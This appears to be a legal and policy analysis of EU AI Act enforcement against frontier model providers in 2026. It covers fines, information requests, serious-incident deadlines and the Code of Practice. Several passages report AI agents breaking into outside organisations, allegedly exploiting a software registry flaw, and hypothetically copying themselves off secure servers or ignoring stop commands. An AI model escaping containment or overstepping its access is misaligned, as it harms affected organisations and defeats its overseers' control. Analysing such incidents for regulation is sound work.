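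Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties, gives misleading answers, refuses access to its model or disobeys an order. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of EUR 40 billion could be fined up to EUR 1.2 billion, and one with a turnover of EUR 100 million could be fined up to EUR 15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The 7% maximum cited in some press reports is for banned AI practices, not for breaches of model providers' duties. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

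### The scientific panel and its alerts

The European Commission appointed a panel of 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve two-year terms, and most work in academia. The members include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who both helped write the Code.

In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, criticised the national quotas that member states had demanded for the panel. Each state was to have at least one expert on it, and 48 of the 60 experts had to come from the EU or four associated countries. Zenner thought experience of uncovering models' dangerous abilities mattered more than nationality. The panel does include people with that experience, among them Charlotte Stix, who led Apollo Research's review of definitions of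 loss of control.

The panel's main formal tool is the "qualified alert" under Article 90. The panel can send one, with reasons, if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the stricter class. An alert allows the Commission to use its powers but doesn't require it to. In practice, alerts are useful because they let the AI Office begin testing a model before anything has gone wrong.

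The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page reports a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring models, and models that improve themselves. The page, last updated on 5 November, doesn't mention any alert.

### The first information requests

Sources disagree about when the AI Office sent its first requests for information. Mondaq gives Saturday 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed them. The same day, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commissioner, as saying that the Commission had used its new powers that week. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, gives Monday 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers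 from the AI Office's first requests for information*, which fits the Commission's statements. The 29 August date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend.

Some of the requests concerned safety and the others copyright. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety questions covered three subjects:

- **Security:** how providers protect their models and the buildings that house them, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model.
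- **External evaluation:** how much access outside evaluators get, and what providers do with safety recommendations from outsiders.
- **Monitoring:** how providers track the use of a model after its release.

In October, Virkkunen added that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

Early reports suggested that the copyright questions alone had gone to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received safety questions and about 20 received copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

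Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, a company that ignores such a request risks a fine only after the Commission has sent a second request. Soares reports that Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

### Did the Hugging Face break-in lead to EU action?

The Commission asked questions about the break-in but has imposed no known penalty. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic's models had gained access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission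 was investigating both companies. The AI Office had sent them formal requests because it found their voluntary answers insufficient.

Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that, as of mid-October, the Commission had only requested information and had not found a breach or imposed a sanction. There was no public sign of either by early December.

The main legal obstacle is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development from the Act before a model goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, warned that this left Europeans "unprotected", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans*. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Act applies from the testing phase if a provider experiences a loss of control that affects the EU's internal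 market.

The European Commission's *Recital 115* page partly supports Regnier. Under the recital, providers should report a serious incident if a model's "development or use" causes one. But a recital can't override the exemption in Article 2(8), which has no exception for accidents that affect the market. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an unplanned escape from a laboratory.

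The critics therefore have the better argument about a model that never reaches the market. The Commission has a much stronger case when it asks how a company contains and monitors the models it already sells, since the exemption doesn't cover those models.

A fine for the break-in itself could also be challenged because the break-in happened in July, when the duties in Article 55 already applied but the fines in Article 101 did not. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits retroactive penalties, so the Commission would probably have to identify a breach that continued after 2 August.

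### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its consequences. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition and notes that industry has criticised many of its terms as vague. An AI system must directly or indirectly cause one of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
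- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act's only deadline is "without undue delay". Measure 9.3 of the Code sets specific ones and adds cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3(49) doesn't mention:

| What the model was involved in | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
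| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider then updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. The shortest deadlines probably apply to outages and cyberattacks because the authorities may still be able to limit the damage. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that the Commission has published a reporting template and that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

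A loss of control that injures nobody may therefore count as a serious incident under the Code but not under the Act's definition. Suppose a model copies itself to an outside server and the provider deletes the copy three days later, before it does any damage. A signatory would have to report this as a cybersecurity breach, but a non-signatory could argue that none of the harms listed in the Act had occurred. Even a signatory might not have to report an incident in which agents ignored a stop command for an hour but never left the company's own network.

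OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to do so, but that future incidents may not be reportable. OpenAI didn't formally report an earlier episode in May involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers revealed it in September and alleged that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the allegation.

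Soares says the Act required OpenAI to report the RubyGems incident. The body of Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* is more cautious than its opening. It quotes a Commission spokesman confirming only that the AI Office had received no formal report, and notes that the Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be to require one. OpenAI probably had nothing to report if the agents only retrieved public information. If they carried out a serious attack, the Code gave OpenAI five days to report it after learning that its models were involved.

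That starting point is a weakness in the rules, because a company with poor monitoring may not learn of an incident for months. This weakness partly explains why the AI Office asked providers how they monitor their models.

### What signing the Code changes in practice

Which companies received the first requests seems to have depended more on their cooperation with the Commission than on whether they had signed the Code. OpenAI and Anthropic are both signatories, and both received requests. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers hadn't received any because they had already been in close dialogue with the Commission. The copyright requests went to companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions.

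Signing a code of practice changes what the AI Office checks. The Office can compare a signatory's conduct with specific commitments, such as the five-day deadline, but must judge a non-signatory's methods directly against the Act. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine, so a signatory that has largely kept its commitments can ask for a lower one.

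Other companies can also prompt an investigation. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) says businesses that build on a model can complain if they think its provider has broken the rules. Whistleblowers also have a tool for reporting. Both could give the AI Office information that a provider would leave out of its own reports.

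### How guidance fills in open terms

The AI Office can make the Code more specific without rewriting it. According to TVN24, Virkkunen said the August requests came with guidance on how external evaluations should work. A company that received this guidance would find it harder to claim that it didn't know what the AI Office expected.

A study that the European Commission published on 28 October 2026 does something similar for Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Measure 8.1 requires a provider to assign four responsibilities:

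- **Oversight:** supervising how the company manages systemic risk.
- **Ownership:** managing the risks that arise from its models.
- **Support and monitoring:** helping those who manage the risks and checking their work.
- **Assurance:** establishing whether the whole arrangement is adequate.

Besides the usual methods of interpretation, the study applies two general principles of EU law: proportionality and *effet utile* (the principle that a rule should have a practical effect). Suppose a provider put a junior employee in charge of monitoring risk, with no access to test results and no way to reach the board. On a purely literal reading, the provider would have assigned the responsibility, but *effet utile* counts against that reading because the assignment would change nothing. Proportionality, by contrast, could let a company with 40 employees combine roles that a large one would separate.

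The study also draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. It recommends priorities for implementing each measure and provides a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, which it considers most in need of clarification. Measure 8.2 requires enough staff, money, information and computing power for the people with these responsibilities, and Measure 8.3 requires a "healthy risk culture". It is easier to write a checklist for an organisation chart than for a culture or a term like "significantly lowering the barriers" to a cyberattack. Like other guidance, the study isn't binding, and a court could reject its interpretation.

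### Can a company be fined for misjudging a risk?

A provider can be fined for assessing a risk badly, but probably not just because its estimate turned out wrong. Article 55 requires a provider to evaluate its model and to assess and mitigate the risks, but it doesn't require every estimate to prove correct. If a provider carefully estimates a 1% chance of a disaster and the disaster happens, that doesn't show the estimate was negligent.

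A provider's best defence is legal certainty, the principle that people must be able to know what the law requires of them. The Court of Justice held in *Könecke* (1984) that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. A provider could argue that the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" fails this test because lawyers can read it in three ways.

That argument probably wouldn't defeat the whole system of fines. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), the Court accepted that a law can be foreseeable even if a company needs legal advice to understand it. It also expected professionals to take special care in assessing the risks of their work. Developers of frontier models can afford better legal and technical advice than most companies.

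The case of AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, suggests how the Commission might handle a first fine. EU competition law bans anti-competitive agreements between companies. In 2003 the Commission applied that ban to AC-Treuhand for helping to run a cartel, although the firm didn't sell the cartel's product. Because this approach was new, the fine was only EUR 1,000. The Commission later fined the firm EUR 348,000 over two other cartels, and the Court upheld the decision in 2015 because the firm could have foreseen it.

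The duty to use state-of-the-art methods makes the standard less predictable, since a test that was adequate in March may be out of date by October. Nuclear law has long had the same problem. In the 1978 *Kalkar* case, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that parliament could require reactors to meet the current "state of science and technology" without defining it. The court reasoned that fixed rules would hold back both technical progress and safety. But *Kalkar* was about licensing a reactor, whereas a fine punishes past conduct. The Commission would therefore have to judge a provider by the methods available when the provider made its assessment.

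Purposive interpretation has a similar limit. It can help the AI Office reject an evasive reading of the Code, but it can't justify a penalty that a careful reader of the law could not have foreseen. The risk of a fine therefore varies greatly with what the provider did:

| What the provider did | Risk of a fine | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gave misleading answers to a formal request | High | The duty is precise |
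| Never considered loss of control | High | The Act's preamble and the Code both name the risk |
| Allowed one attempt at each hacking task, despite research showing that repeated attempts matter | Considerable | It should have known that the result was too low |
| Ruled out discrimination after a careful comparison with weaker models | Low | The Act's definition supports its reasoning |
| Used the best available methods but underestimated the danger | Low | It wasn't negligent |

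For the most disputed risks, the Commission is probably safer issuing an order under Article 93 than starting with a fine. An order is easier to justify because it concerns what the provider must do next and doesn't depend on whether anyone was negligent. If the provider disobeys, the Commission can fine it for that without having to argue about what "systemic" means.

### Staff and access to models

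The AI Office is small for this work. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported in June 2026 that 40 people worked on AI safety. If all 40 dealt only with the roughly 10 companies that received safety questions, each company would have about four people assigned to it. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported in July that the Commission was adding 38 people. The New Indian Express put the total at around 125 in the autumn, which is below Agence Europe's 140, so the figures may count different groups of staff. Benifei and Pandit said that the AI Office needed more people and technical expertise.

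The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These will be useful only if the Commission can get access to the models. The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of US export control orders, and that an EU official said this could happen again. Article 92 obliges a provider to give access, but it can't lift US legal restrictions.

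Fines could also provoke a political backlash. Soares reports that US President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission fined Google EUR 890 million under the Digital Markets Act in July. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of several organisations that urged the Commission to use its new powers early, expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". That period ends in early February 2027.

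### How the Code can change

Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of codes of practice, particularly as technical standards emerge, but doesn't set a date. The Code's chairs recommended a two-year cycle, which would put the first review in about July 2027.

The incidents of 2026 have already suggested some changes to the Code. A new version could define which escapes from testing a provider must report, or require stricter tests before a company uses a model internally. But extending the Act to models it exempts, or binding companies that don't sign the Code, would need new legislation.
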